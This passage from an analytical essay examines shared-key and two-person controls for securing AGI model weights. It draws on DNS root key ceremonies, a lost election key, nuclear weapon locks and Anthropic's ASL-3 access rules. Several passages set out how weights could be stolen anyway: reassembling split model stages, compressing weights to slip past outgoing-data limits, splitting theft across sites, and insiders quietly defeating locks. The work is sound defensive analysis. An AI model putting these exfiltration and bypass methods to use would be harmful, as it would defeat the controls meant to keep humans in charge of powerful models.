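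The harm from a false shutdown depends on what the switch does. Cutting the power might lose a few days' work. The newsletter edition of the note concedes that the United States plausibly wouldn't accept kill switches at all. It also mentions a milder variant in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy its own if it thinks others are breaking the agreement. A mistake would then be expensive, and the United States would keep whatever chips it owned.

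A shutdown switch in Virginia is also on American soil. If it works by receiving a signal from Berlin or Tokyo, it fails open: American soldiers could cut the cable before the signal arrived, and the machines would keep running. The alternative is a chip or data centre that stops unless it keeps receiving fresh permission. Cutting the cable would then shut it down, but so could any ordinary network failure. Forethought doesn't say which design it has in mind, but only the second would be much use against a government that controls the building.

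The kill switches and the split key are more useful together. While a model is running, its readable weights are in the computers' memory, so it doesn't need the governments' shares. Cutting the power clears that memory and leaves only the encrypted file on disk, which takes six shares to decrypt. A working switch could therefore lock the weights again after the project had unlocked them, as long as nobody had saved a readable copy.

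### Weights in use

Those readable copies are a serious weakness in the plan. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* explains that they exist during training as well as when the model is in use. The newest weights therefore sit on the project's machines for months before there is a finished file to lock. After deployment, copies would be running all day in many data centres. Forethought's example of the danger is the United States taking over the data centres after the project has created AGI, when they would be most likely to contain unlocked weights.

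Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are the standard way to protect weights while a model is running, and they would help against an administrator who tries to look at them. But NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes physical attacks and side channels (leaks through things like timing or power use) from the threats its protected processors defend against. A government that has seized a data centre would have time to take the machines apart. Anthropic also warns, in a paper on running models inside TEEs, that insecure backups can defeat the protection entirely.

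In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (May 2026) proposed a way to train and run a model without any participant ever having all of its weights. They work at Pluralis Research, a company that wants to let strangers train large models together over the internet and share the income. Anyone who obtained a complete copy of a model would have no reason to keep paying to use it.

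Their design starts from a common way of spreading a model over many machines. A language model is a chain of layers, and each participant holds one stage of the chain, processes the numbers that come in and passes the results to the next participant. A thief could still collect every stage by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names, so the system keeps changing the weights of neighbouring stages in ways that cancel out. For example, if one stage multiplies its input by 6 and the next multiplies by 5, together they multiply by 30. If the first doubles its number to 12 and the second halves its own to 2.5, the product is still 30. But a thief who copied the 6 before the change and the 2.5 after it gets 15. In the real system the numbers are large matrices. One stage generates a random matrix T, multiplies its outgoing weights by T and sends T to its neighbour, which multiplies its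 incoming weights by the inverse of T. Both then discard T.

Long and colleagues applied 10,000 of these changes to two small open models, with half a billion and one billion parameters, and found almost no effect on the quality of the output. Making a change every 30 seconds slowed the larger model by about 3% and increased its memory use by about 10%. Three versions of GPT-2 trained as well with the changes as without them. When the researchers stitched together a full set of mismatched pieces, as a thief might, retraining the model until it worked again took at least 60% of the computing needed to train one from scratch.

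They ran all of this as simulations on single machines, with models far smaller than any AGI would be. The security argument also assumes that an attacker controls only a small part of the network, and the United States would control half. For models of the usual design, Long and colleagues estimate the chance of a successful theft as about (T − 2)(3pR)^S, where T is the number of changes made so far, p is the attacker's share of the machines, R is the number of copies of each stage and S is the number of stages. With 1% of the machines, three copies and ten stages, an attacker would have about a 1 in 29,000 chance after a million changes, which would take nearly a year at one every 30 seconds. An attacker with half of the machines wouldn't need to combine pieces from different times. If the system assigned machines at random, that attacker would hold at least one copy of a given stage with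 probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, and a full matching set with probability 0.875¹⁰, or about 26%, at any one time. After a few reassignments, the theft would be almost certain.

Because the governments would know who owned each data centre, they could choose where to put each stage of the model instead of assigning stages at random. They could keep some stages permanently outside the United States, so that the American data centres never held the whole model. Producing each word would then require sending data across an ocean at least once, which would slow the model down considerably. A country with most of the layers could also hold those fixed and train replacements for the missing ones, at a cost that would depend on how many were missing.

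Long and colleagues acknowledge that their design prevents anyone from inspecting the weights or disabling them, which rules out some safety tests. This is also a drawback for Pluralis, but it matters more for an AGI project. Forethought's draft treaty calls for extensive testing to reduce the risk of losing control of AGI, and some of the most useful tests may involve looking inside the model.

### Training another model

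Even if the weights were locked perfectly, the United States could still train new ones. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their own system has the same limit, because anyone with enough computing power can train their own model when the code and data are open.

The United States would be in an excellent position to train another model. Forethought would have the project contract development out to one or more companies, and gives Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples. All three are American or American-owned. Their researchers would know how they had built the first model, and half of the chips would already be in the country. The treaty's ban on unapproved training above 10²⁷ arithmetic operations would do little to stop a government that had just seized the data centres.

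The lock would delay the United States. If the whole project had taken four months for the original training run, the American half of the chips would need about eight to repeat it. Forethought thinks that even the ability to pause for a few months could be enormously valuable while AI is improving very fast, so eight months' warning would be useful. The other founders could use it to negotiate, or to unlock the existing model themselves with their eight shares. But the delay would shrink each year as better methods reduced the computing needed for the same result, and a government that planned its defection in advance could start the second run in secret before anyone knew there was a dispute.

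The project could try to protect its methods as well as its weights, and RAND (2026) has extended its earlier framework for securing model weights to cover algorithms. Threshold cryptography does little to protect methods, because researchers have to understand them to do their work, and the project can't divide that understanding into nine shares.

The remaining option is to restrict the supply of chips, where the allies' position is strongest. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and Germany and Japan supply parts and materials that chipmakers need. Refusing to sell would hold back the next generation of American data centres but would not affect the ones already running, which might be enough to train the second model.

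## Shared keys in use: the internet's root key and a lost election key

The nine-government lock is only a proposal, but people outside AI have used shared keys for years. Since 2010, a group of outside volunteers has helped to operate the key at the top of the internet's naming system, and the arrangement has kept working through a jammed safe, a pandemic and two changes of key. But in November 2025, an association of professional cryptographers could not count the votes in its election because one of the three key holders had lost his key.

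### What the root key signs

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates a name such as example.org into a computer's numerical address. Internet providers and companies run servers called resolvers, which look up these addresses for their users. If an attacker gives a resolver a false address for a bank's website, the bank's customers may end up on a copy of the site. The DNSSEC extensions let the owners of names sign their records, so that a resolver can check the signature and reject a forgery.

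The resolver also has to check that the signing key is genuine, so each level of the naming system authenticates the keys of the level below. The chain starts at the root zone, the list of top-level domains such as .org and .jp. According to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), the root zone has a single key signing key, which signs the zone signing keys, and these sign the contents of the list. Resolvers that check signatures keep the public half of the key signing key, also called the root key, in their settings.

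Verisign, an American company, holds the zone signing keys, and ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's names, operates the root key through its IANA function. According to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), a month or two before each signing ceremony Verisign sends IANA a file containing the public keys it needs signed for the next calendar quarter.

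### Who has to be in the room

IANA keeps the root key in hardware security modules (HSMs) at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. Each site hosts two ceremonies a year. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate an HSM, and they must stay while it is active. None of the officers may be affiliated with ICANN or Verisign.

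Each site has its own seven officers. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists all 14 officers and 12 people in reserve. The 14 come from countries including Chile, Sri Lanka, Tanzania and Iceland. IANA calls more than three officers to each ceremony in case someone's flight is late.

Each officer takes home an ordinary metal key. It opens a deposit box inside a safe at the site, and the box contains a smart card that helps to activate the HSM. The PIN for every card is 11223344, which IANA publishes in its policy, so the security depends on the boxes, the safes and the people watching. IANA's staff need the officers' keys to get at the cards, unless they break open the boxes. The officers can't reach the HSMs without the staff, so even if all seven officers at a site conspired, they couldn't sign anything on their own.

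A typical ceremony takes three to four hours and follows a written script. IANA streams it live and then publishes the records. *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (IANA, 2026) provides the August 2026 ceremony's annotated script, footage from three cameras, logs and the signing computer's operating system, so an expert who trusts nobody in the room can still look for discrepancies. IANA (2026) also announced that a sixteenth consecutive audit had found no exceptions in how the root key is run, though an audit of procedures can't show how they would hold up against ICANN's own leadership.

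Seven other people hold recovery shares, which are pieces of a separate key that encrypts the backups of the root key. Any five shares can rebuild that separate key. IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives* suggests keeping the share in a deposit box at a local bank. Each holder typically sends IANA a photograph of the share and a secret phrase once a year, and travels to a ceremony every five years to test or update the card that stores the share. Five dishonest holders couldn't forge a signature on their own, because the encrypted backups stay at IANA's sites. IANA doesn't need the holders in normal times, so a lost share is a problem to fix but doesn't stop the next ceremony.

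### A jammed safe and a pandemic

In February 2020, workers were replacing the locks on the two safes in El Segundo because the manufacturer had discontinued the old model. One safe holds the HSMs and the other holds the deposit boxes, and a ceremony needs both. The first replacement went smoothly, but the old lock on the second safe failed and the door wouldn't open.

APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), written by one of the officers, describes what followed. The representatives had travelled from around the world, and they usually stay only for the ceremony day and a backup day. IANA needed three of them to wait while a locksmith drilled into the safe, and it found three who could. The drilling was meant to take a few hours but took two days. The group held the ceremony on the evening of Saturday 15 February, skipping a few optional steps, and the officer just caught a postponed flight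 to Australia.

If one of the three had gone home, IANA would still have had time to call everyone back or change the plans for the next ceremony in Culpeper, because it signs for each quarter well before the quarter starts. The August 2026 ceremony, for example, took place seven weeks before its signatures were needed. Without this lead time, a broken lock could have become an emergency for the whole internet.

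The pandemic was harder because officers might be unable to travel for months. Under IANA's normal rules, no signature may be valid for more than 21 days or expire more than 180 days ahead. On 7 April 2020, IANA added an exception for long disruptions that lets the officers sign for a longer period at one ceremony. IANA stores the extra signatures and passes them to Verisign as they fall due. In November it added rules for storing them and required executive approval. Wessels and Arends (2026) write in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* that remote attendance replaced in-person ceremonies and normal ceremonies did not resume until 2022.

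The exception kept the system running but somewhat reduced the officers' power. An officer who has helped sign for the next year can't withhold approval if ICANN misbehaves in the third month. An AGI project whose key holders couldn't meet would also be tempted to collect approvals in advance. That would be riskier for the project, because its key holders would be approving the use of models that nobody had yet tested.

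### Replacing the key

IANA aims to replace the root key about every three years, even if nothing is wrong with it. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* explains that regular changes keep procedures and software able to adopt a new key. An operator who has never changed a key may find out during an emergency that some equipment can't switch to a new one.

The root key has changed less regularly than planned. ICANN and Verisign meant to make the first change in October 2017, but data from resolvers suggested that some didn't have the new key, so they waited a year. The second change took eight more years, partly because of the pandemic. IANA generated a new key in April 2023 but abandoned it because the manufacturer no longer supported the HSMs that protected it. IANA then moved to HSMs from a different vendor and generated the current key in April 2024.

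HSMs need an end-of-life plan too, since someone might later try to extract a key from a discarded one. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) records the destruction of two HSMs at Culpeper around the April 2026 ceremony. IANA destroyed two more, numbered 5W and 6W, at El Segundo on 12 August. Both destructions were scheduled agenda items. Another HSM did the signing in August, so IANA kept its ability to sign.

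The August ceremony also produced signatures for use if the change of key went wrong. The logs list separate sets for moving to the new key, for backing out of the move and for extending the phase before it. If the change had caused serious trouble in October, Verisign and IANA could have gone back to the old key without first assembling three officers in California.

The new key, published in the root zone since January 2025, took over on 11 October 2026. Under the automatic procedure, a resolver begins to trust a new key after detecting it there for 30 days with the old key's signature. Wessels and Arends found that, after about 500 days, more than 95% of the resolvers that report their keys had the new one.

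Four days after the change, ICANN announced that the switch had gone as planned and that it was assessing reports of affected systems, according to the Japanese registry JPRS's notice *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). The German newsletter Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* reported no known major disruption but found two isolated complaints. An administrator reported that mail servers running Ubuntu 22.04 or older could no longer look up signed domains, which left emails stuck. The owner of an ASUS router said its software recognized only the old key.

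IANA plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027. ICANN also intends to generate another key in 2027 with a different signature method, and to retire the current method in 2029. So the system can replace its signature method as well as its keys, which the owner of a chip with a built-in method can't do.

### What the representatives cannot do

The officers don't control what is in the root zone. At a ceremony they help sign a short list of keys, including one that Verisign then uses to sign the list of domains. If ICANN and Verisign agreed to delete a country's domain next week, Verisign could sign the altered list with a key the officers had already approved.

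They couldn't hold out for long against ICANN either. Five of the seven officers at a site would have to refuse to block signing there, and ten of the 14 would have to refuse to block it at both sites. Even then, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) tells staff to film the event and drill open the deposit boxes if the officers are unavailable and time is short. If the sites are out of reach as well, staff can generate a temporary key in another HSM and publish it. IANA wrote these steps for disasters, but drilling would also open the box of an officer who refused to come.

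The override makes sense because the system fails closed. Once the signatures expire, resolvers that check them would reject the root zone, and their users would lose access to most of the internet. In terms of the break-even rule, blocking a necessary signature would do so much harm that few people would want a lock with no override.

ICANN could make a temporary key in an afternoon, but the key would not work everywhere at once. Each operator of a resolver chooses which root key to trust, usually by accepting what the software vendor supplies, and can turn off the checking altogether. If the old key were out of reach, ICANN couldn't use it to sign the new one, so the automatic 30-day procedure wouldn't work. Operators around the world would have to install the new key by hand or through a software update, and many lookups would fail until they did.

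Drilling the boxes avoids this obstacle, since everyone already trusts the existing key. ICANN would still risk discovery, and operators could stop trusting a key it had misused. The arrangement therefore protects well against a thief or a rogue employee, but much less against ICANN itself, which controls the buildings and can call the locksmith.

An AGI project's leaders would be in a stronger position than ICANN's, because a model, unlike a root key, is useful even if outsiders don't trust it. If the leaders drilled open a box and decrypted the model, they could run it on their own computers whether or not anyone outside accepted what they had done. Copying IANA's ceremonies would therefore not reproduce what may be the strongest constraint on ICANN, its dependence on resolver operators. An AGI project would need other outsiders whose cooperation its leaders couldn't do without, such as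 chip suppliers.

### The election nobody could count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) runs the leading academic conferences on cryptography. It holds its elections on Helios, an online voting system that adds up votes while they are still encrypted, so that only the totals need decrypting. For the 2025 election, three members of the election committee each generated a key, and decrypting the result required all three.

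One of the three trustees, Moti Yung, permanently lost his key. The IACR called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" in its announcement, reproduced in Gutmann (2025), *When your security is too secure*. The encrypted votes were intact and the other two trustees had their keys, but it was still technically impossible to obtain the result. Yung resigned. According to Schneier (2025), *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, the association annulled the vote and would hold it again with a threshold of two keys out of three. It also promised the trustees clearer written procedures and appointed Michel Abdalla to replace Yung, as Turner reported for the news site Digit.

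Cryptographers had long known about this weakness. In *REACTIVE* (2024), Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira pointed out that requiring every trustee's key makes an election more fragile than giving one person the only key, because there are more keys to lose and losing any one of them ruins the election. Software was also part of the problem, because Helios did not yet support a two-out-of-three setting, according to a host of Security Cryptography Whatever in *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025), a podcast episode with a specialist in voting systems.

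Benaloh and colleagues also describe a way to get the same effect with the simple software. Three trustees sit round a table, and each gives a copy of their key to the person on their left. Each trustee then has two of the three keys, so any two of them have the full set. If the IACR's trustees had done this, another trustee could have supplied the missing key.

### Loss against collusion

The IACR required all three keys to stop any two trustees from acting together without the third's knowledge. With a threshold of two, any two trustees could decrypt individual ballots and see how colleagues voted, or look at the running totals while voting was still open. Falsifying the final count would be harder, because systems of this type let outsiders check the result.

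The table compares several arrangements, assuming that each holder independently has a 2% chance of losing a key and a 5% chance of being willing to join a plot. Both percentages are invented.

| Arrangement | Too many keys lost | Enough holders willing to collude |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 2% | 5% |
| 3-of-3 | 5.9% | 0.013% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.12% | 0.73% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.008% | 0.12% |
| 5-of-7 | 0.026% | 0.0006% |

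With a 3-of-3 threshold, an election is lost if at least one key goes missing, which has a probability of 1 − 0.98³. With 2-of-3, at least two keys have to go missing, which has a probability of 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³. The IACR's change therefore makes a lost election about 50 times less likely but a successful plot 58 times more likely.

Adding people eases the trade-off. With 3-of-5, it still takes three trustees to read the votes, as in the original election, but the association can lose two keys and still read them. IANA's recovery shares use 5-of-7, which requires more people to cooperate than 2-of-3 does and tolerates more lost shares. The IACR could presumably find five trustees among its members, though it would also need software that supports 3-of-5.

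The figures for collusion are probably too optimistic. Benaloh and colleagues observe that election trustees rarely have the expertise or equipment to act independently. They tend to use the same software on machines that someone else provides, and they press the buttons they are told to press. If one faulty program handles all seven shares, a thief can steal them all by exploiting that program. The same doubt applies to the directors of an AGI project, who would probably hold their keys on devices that the project's own security team set up.

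The threshold also affects how easily directors can obstruct a decision on purpose. When every share is necessary, a director who wants to stop an AGI project from deploying a model can claim to have lost their share, and the others may have no way to tell whether this is true. Under a lower threshold, several directors would have to make the same claim.

### Why one key was replaceable

The keys' different jobs explain much of the difference in outcome. The root key is used to make new signatures, so if IANA lost it entirely, it could create another, and everyone would use that after a painful transition. The election key was needed to decrypt votes that members had already cast, which a new key couldn't do, so the IACR could only ask its members to vote again.

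An AGI project would have both kinds of key. If it lost the key that approves training runs, it could replace it, as with the root key, provided it had an agreed way to appoint new signatories and the chips would accept a new key. If it lost the key that decrypts a finished model, it would have to train the model again, much as losing the election key meant holding a second vote, but retraining could take months. So the decryption key most needs a generous threshold and spare shares.

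IANA's officers also use their keys at regular ceremonies, so they tend to find a faulty lock or card while there is still time to repair it. IANA's recovery plan covers the loss of up to four shares and the loss of more than four. IANA has a second site, and its *Trusted Community Representative Roles* asks representatives to be ready for an emergency ceremony at 48 to 72 hours' notice. The IACR's trustees, by contrast, needed their keys to count the votes after polling had closed, when it was too late to issue new ones.

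A project could rehearse similarly by having its key holders jointly decrypt a harmless test file every few months. With threshold cryptography, they could do this without rebuilding the key or touching the model. The project would learn early if anyone had lost a share, and the remaining holders could issue a new set while they still had enough shares to do it.

Planned key replacement would transfer less well to an AGI project. When IANA revokes a root key, a stolen copy becomes useless against any resolver that has dropped that key. A project can replace its holders' shares or encrypt its stored model under a new key, but neither step would affect a decrypted copy of the weights that someone had already taken.

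## Nuclear weapon locks and the two-person rule

The United States has put coded locks on nuclear weapons since the 1960s, and it requires two people to watch each other whenever they are near a weapon or its controls. These safeguards are much older than the root key's ceremonies. They are also harder to get right, because the people who run them must be able to launch within minutes. They restrain thieves, allies and junior officers, but not the president, who can order a launch without anyone else's consent.

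### Locks for weapons in Europe

In the 1950s, the United States feared that Soviet tanks would overrun Western Europe, but for political reasons it could not station an army there large enough to stop them. It relied on nuclear weapons instead, and let the forces of some NATO allies carry them. Under American law, only the president could authorise their use, but in practice little enforced this. At one German airfield, American inspectors found a German pilot sitting in a plane loaded with working nuclear weapons. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to take off without permission, but Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist with the inspectors, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

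In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered the installation of permissive action links (PALs), coded locks that keep a weapon from arming. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) identifies distrust of allies as the original motive, but the locks also guard against enemy soldiers, terrorists, and American troops acting on their own or under pressure. According to a supporting memorandum, since partly declassified, the equipment would protect against "individual psychotics" and deter unauthorised use by the forces holding the weapons. The worry extended to senior officers. One general who had served under Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command (SAC), recalled fearing that Power "was not stable".

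The armed forces opposed the locks because they resented the suggestion that they couldn't be trusted and feared that a lock might fail in a war. Bellovin writes that they later accepted the locks because they could station locked weapons near the front without giving the Soviet army usable bombs if it captured them. Installation was still slow. Twelve years after Kennedy's order, some American weapons in Greece or Turkey had no lock, and the army and air force of one of those countries apparently confronted each other over them.

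### How the locks work

The details of the locks are secret, but the general principles are public. A thief can defeat a lock by finding the code or by bypassing the lock. Designers worried most about bypassing, so they buried the lock deep inside the weapon, where it interrupts a circuit needed to arm the weapon. Computers Are Bad's *nuclear safety* (2023), an essay on a technology blog, compares the sealed interior to a bank vault built into the bomb. The arming signal has to pass through "strong links", which let through only the right signal. "Weak links" break easily, so anyone who forces a way in ruins the weapon. Troops who are about to lose a weapon can also disable it themselves. On one type of bomb, they do this by pulling a handle.

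Recent codes have six or twelve digits, and the weapon permanently disables itself after too many wrong ones. This limit makes such short codes safe. If a weapon allowed ten tries (an invented figure) at a six-digit code, a thief who guessed at random would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of unlocking it. The same code would be useless on an encrypted model, because a thief could copy the file and have a computer try all million possibilities almost instantly. An AGI project can use a long key instead, or keep the key in an HSM that limits guesses. But it can't make a stolen copy destroy itself, since an encrypted file is only data.

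### Two officers, two keys

The two-person rule is meant to guard against people who are supposed to know a code, since the code alone can't stop them. In the early Cold War, the United States stored the nuclear cores of its weapons in separate vaults, with mechanical locks that required two people to be present. Some later weapons had four-digit combination locks designed so that two people could each know half. Someone who knows two of the four digits has only 100 combinations left to try, so this is weaker than Shamir's scheme, where one share reveals nothing about the secret.

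Launching America's land-based missiles takes more than one pair of officers. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a report for the Federation of American Scientists, describes a squadron of 50 missiles with five crews of two officers each. A crew compares the codes in the order with codes from a safe, enters the war plan and unlocks the missiles. Both officers then turn their keys together to cast one "vote", and two votes launch the missiles. Four officers can therefore launch even if the other six refuse. In effect this is a 2-of-5 threshold. It protects much better against missing crews than against crews who object, which suits a force that expects to lose some launch centres in an attack.

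The rule's value depends on how independent the two people are. Suppose one officer in a thousand would be willing to misuse a weapon. If officers are paired at random and never influence each other, both will be willing in one pair in a million. If a willing officer can persuade or frighten one partner in ten, both will go along with misusing a weapon in about one pair in 5,000.

A cheating scandal among missile officers gives some reason to doubt that independence. In 2014, Air Force investigators found 34 officers cheating on their monthly certification exams, and the Air Force had decertified 92 by the end of its investigations, according to NTI's *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes*. Helping someone cheat on an exam is far less serious than helping him start a war, but the scandal suggests that officers whose job includes watching one another will sometimes conceal one another's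 misconduct.

Even two honest and independent officers can check only that an order is authentic. As Knight-Boyle points out, a crew in an underground bunker has almost no idea why the president gave the order, so it has no basis for judging whether the order is lawful. Adding more crews would not help, because they would all see the same message.

### Eight zeros

The Air Force also had locks on the Minuteman missiles in American silos, and Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, believed he had personally arranged for them. In 2004, Bruce Blair, the researcher who reconstructed the Perimeter test, told him that everyone had known the combination. McNamara replied that he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged".

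Blair (2004), in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, wrote that SAC had set the locks to 00000000 because it worried less about an unauthorised launch than about a lock obstructing an authorised one. According to a National Park Service biography, he served in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974, including as a launch officer responsible for ten Minuteman missiles, with backup responsibility for 40 more. Blair wrote that his checklist required crews to make sure nobody had accidentally dialled in any digit other than zero. SAC activated the locks in 1977.

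The Air Force denied this, telling the House Armed Services Committee that crews had never used eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile (Nextgov, *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'*, January 2014).

Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own documents. In the 1973 operating manual, the code dials are set to eight zeros "under normal conditions", and the launch checklist has no step for entering any other code. Unlock codes first appear in the 1978 edition. SAC's official history of 1977 describes removing the enable code from the launch centres and installing panels that needed a code sent with the launch order.

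These documents make it very likely that, before 1977, crews could launch without a code from outside. The Air Force's denial could still be true if the Air Force didn't count the zeros as a code. Computers Are Bad, which doubts the story as Blair first told it, suggests that the zeros may date from a transitional stage, when SAC had installed the equipment but not yet put it into service. But if the locks went in before McNamara left office in 1968, that stage lasted at least nine years. The evidence that SAC chose zeros to defeat the lock is weaker, since it rests mainly on Blair's word.

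SAC changed the system to save money. It wanted fewer crews, which meant that each would be on duty more often, so it decided to let one officer nap during a shift. Crews had been doing this for years in breach of the two-person rule, Blair writes, and the Air Force had ignored it. To permit it officially, SAC needed a technical barrier to replace the second officer who would otherwise be awake. It adopted a working lock once that let it cut staff, much as the generals in Europe had accepted PALs once these let them move weapons forward.

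A safeguard that only slows its operators down is much less secure. Strategic Air Command (SAC) had to be ready for war, and it also wrote the checklists and controlled the panels, so it could make the lock useless without removing it. An AGI project's engineers could do the same. If a missing signature can interrupt a service with millions of users, they may leave a signing key on a server where a script can use it. The board would still see a lock on the system diagram. It could discover the problem by having an outsider try to load the model without approval, just as McNamara could have asked a crew to try to enable a missile without a code from headquarters. IANA's smart cards also have a trivial PIN, but IANA publishes it and relies on other barriers, so nobody is misled.

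Real codes can remain usable after the order they came with has ended. Blair, Philippe and Weiner (2020), in *Right of Launch*, explain that a president who orders a limited strike can send codes for only the chosen missiles, but one who fears losing contact has reasons to release the universal code as well. That code would make it physically possible for the crews to fire everything they have. Changing the codes afterwards often takes a full day at a missile base and longer for submarines, some of which need days or weeks to reach port. An AGI project that collected approvals in advance would run the same risk.

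### The president needs no second key

To order a launch, the president reads out a code from a card that he or his aide carries. The code only confirms his identity. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, states that he doesn't need the agreement of military leaders or Congress, and that neither can overrule him.

Officers must refuse an illegal order, which gives them some discretion. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that if a president called without warning, he would first ask what was happening and whether vital interests were at stake. The Congressional Research Service expects such doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal.

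Worried officials have twice tried informally to require a second person's consent to a president's launch order. In 1974, Defence Secretary James Schlesinger told officers to check with him or Henry Kissinger if President Nixon ordered a launch. General Mark Milley, the country's most senior military officer, asked officers to call him if such an order came in the last months of President Trump's first term. Knight-Boyle notes that nobody had to obey either man.

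Sole authority began as a restraint on the military. The secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved the order to bomb Hiroshima. The day after the Nagasaki bombing, President Truman barred any further use without his express authority, telling his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. In 1948 he said he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop a bomb. One of the main arguments for sole authority is still that an elected civilian makes the decision and everyone knows whose order counts.

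The other main argument is speed. Missiles from Russia would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and missiles from submarines perhaps half that, so the president might have less than ten minutes to decide. If a second official had to agree but was dead, out of reach or unwilling, the country might be unable to respond. Sole authority has a similar problem, since the president can be killed too. President Eisenhower dealt with it by giving some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons. For about a decade, standing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. In 1968, President Johnson's advisers unanimously urged him to revise those orders.

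The case for requiring a second person's consent is strongest when the United States would be striking first, because no missiles are on their way and there is usually time to ask. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) called for major changes to constrain a president who wanted to strike first without apparent cause. Sen. Markey's office also made a constitutional argument in a letter to President Biden, saying that only Congress can declare war and that no act of war is clearer than a nuclear first strike.

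Several bills in the 2025–26 Congress follow this reasoning, though none has become law. The *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* would require Congress to approve a first strike. Another bill would require the defence secretary to certify to congressional leaders that the order was valid and legal. Rep. Scott Peters' office says that bill makes an exception for defending the country or its allies from nuclear attack. A third would only require the defence secretary to notify Congress before carrying out an order without a declaration of war.

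The war with Iran made the issue more urgent in 2026. In May, Slovic and McDermott's *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape' in Iran* argued that the president's psychological traits increased the risk of nuclear use. Kyrylenko's *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran* reported that by November more than 200 organisations were urging Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran.

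Knight-Boyle doubts that requiring a second person's consent would work. Officials would have to decide whether an attack was already under way before they knew which rule applied, and a defence secretary is unlikely to oppose the president who appointed them. She concludes that sole authority may be the best option as long as nuclear weapons exist, and she takes this as a reason to abolish them.

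An AGI project that copied the American arrangements would be well protected against its engineers but not at all against its head. The need for speed would justify this much less than it does for nuclear weapons, because starting a training run or releasing a model can usually wait a day for another signature. The decisions that can't wait are mostly decisions to stop something, such as disconnecting a model that is attacking other systems. The project could let one person make those alone if it accepted some false alarms.

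Knight-Boyle's objection about appointees is harder to answer, since it applies to any deputy whom the head can dismiss. Naming several deputies, any one of whom could approve, would solve the problem of absence, but the head could then look for one willing to approve. If each of five deputies independently had a 10% chance of approving a bad order, there would be a 41% chance that at least one would approve it. A two-person rule is also only a request, like Schlesinger's and Milley's, unless the lock itself requires the second signature.

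## Two-person approval at AI companies

Since May 2025, Anthropic's access controls have blocked any employee from reaching its model weights until another person approves the request. This makes it much harder for a hacker to steal the weights with one employee's login. It does less to restrain Anthropic's leaders, because they employ the person asking, the person approving, and the staff who run the approval system.

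The two-person approval rule is part of ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), a standard Anthropic adopted when it released its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the rule as one of more than 100 new controls, which also include software allow-lists and limits on outgoing data.

### How the controls work

To request access to the weights, an employee has to use a physical security key, so a stolen password isn't enough. They also have to give a reason, and a second person has to approve the request when it is made. The permission expires automatically. A thief who has taken over one account would therefore have to fool or compromise someone else too, and do it again when the permission expired.

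The allow-lists protect employees' computers by blocking every program that nobody has approved, whereas ordinary antivirus software blocks only programs it recognises as harmful. If an employee opens an infected attachment, the malware won't run, even if it is new. Anthropic expects the allow-lists to stop only the less sophisticated malware. An attacker can still misuse an approved program, and whoever maintains the list can add to it.

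Limits on outgoing data slow the theft of model weights because the weights are so large. Suppose a model takes up two terabytes, like the trillion-parameter model in the nine-government example. A thief could copy it in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. Under a hypothetical limit of 10 megabytes per second, the copy would take about 2.3 days. This limit needn't interrupt a text service, because a million words per second would use only about 6 megabytes per second. A thief who used a tenth of the allowance to avoid attention would need 23 days.

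A thief could cut the delay from 2.3 days to 14 hours by storing each parameter in four bits instead of 16, which shrinks the file to a quarter of its size, usually with some loss of quality. A thief with access to five separately limited sites could take a fifth of the smaller file from each in under three hours. Someone who walks out with a disk avoids the limit entirely. The delay also helps only if somebody notices the traffic and stops it. Anthropic called its first limits "preliminary" and said it expected to tighten them until removing the weights unnoticed became very difficult.

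### Whom the controls were meant to stop

Anthropic designed ASL-3 to stop criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate spies and state programmes that attack many targets at once. The standard doesn't cover state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, or about ten other groups with similar resources. It also excludes "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as people who have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

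Anyone entitled to make a request through the two-party system is therefore a sophisticated insider, and the standard excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats it covers. The second approval is still an obstacle to them, but Anthropic doesn't claim that it would stop them. Before May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic (2026) dates the broader exclusion to 14 May 2025, the month it activated the standard.

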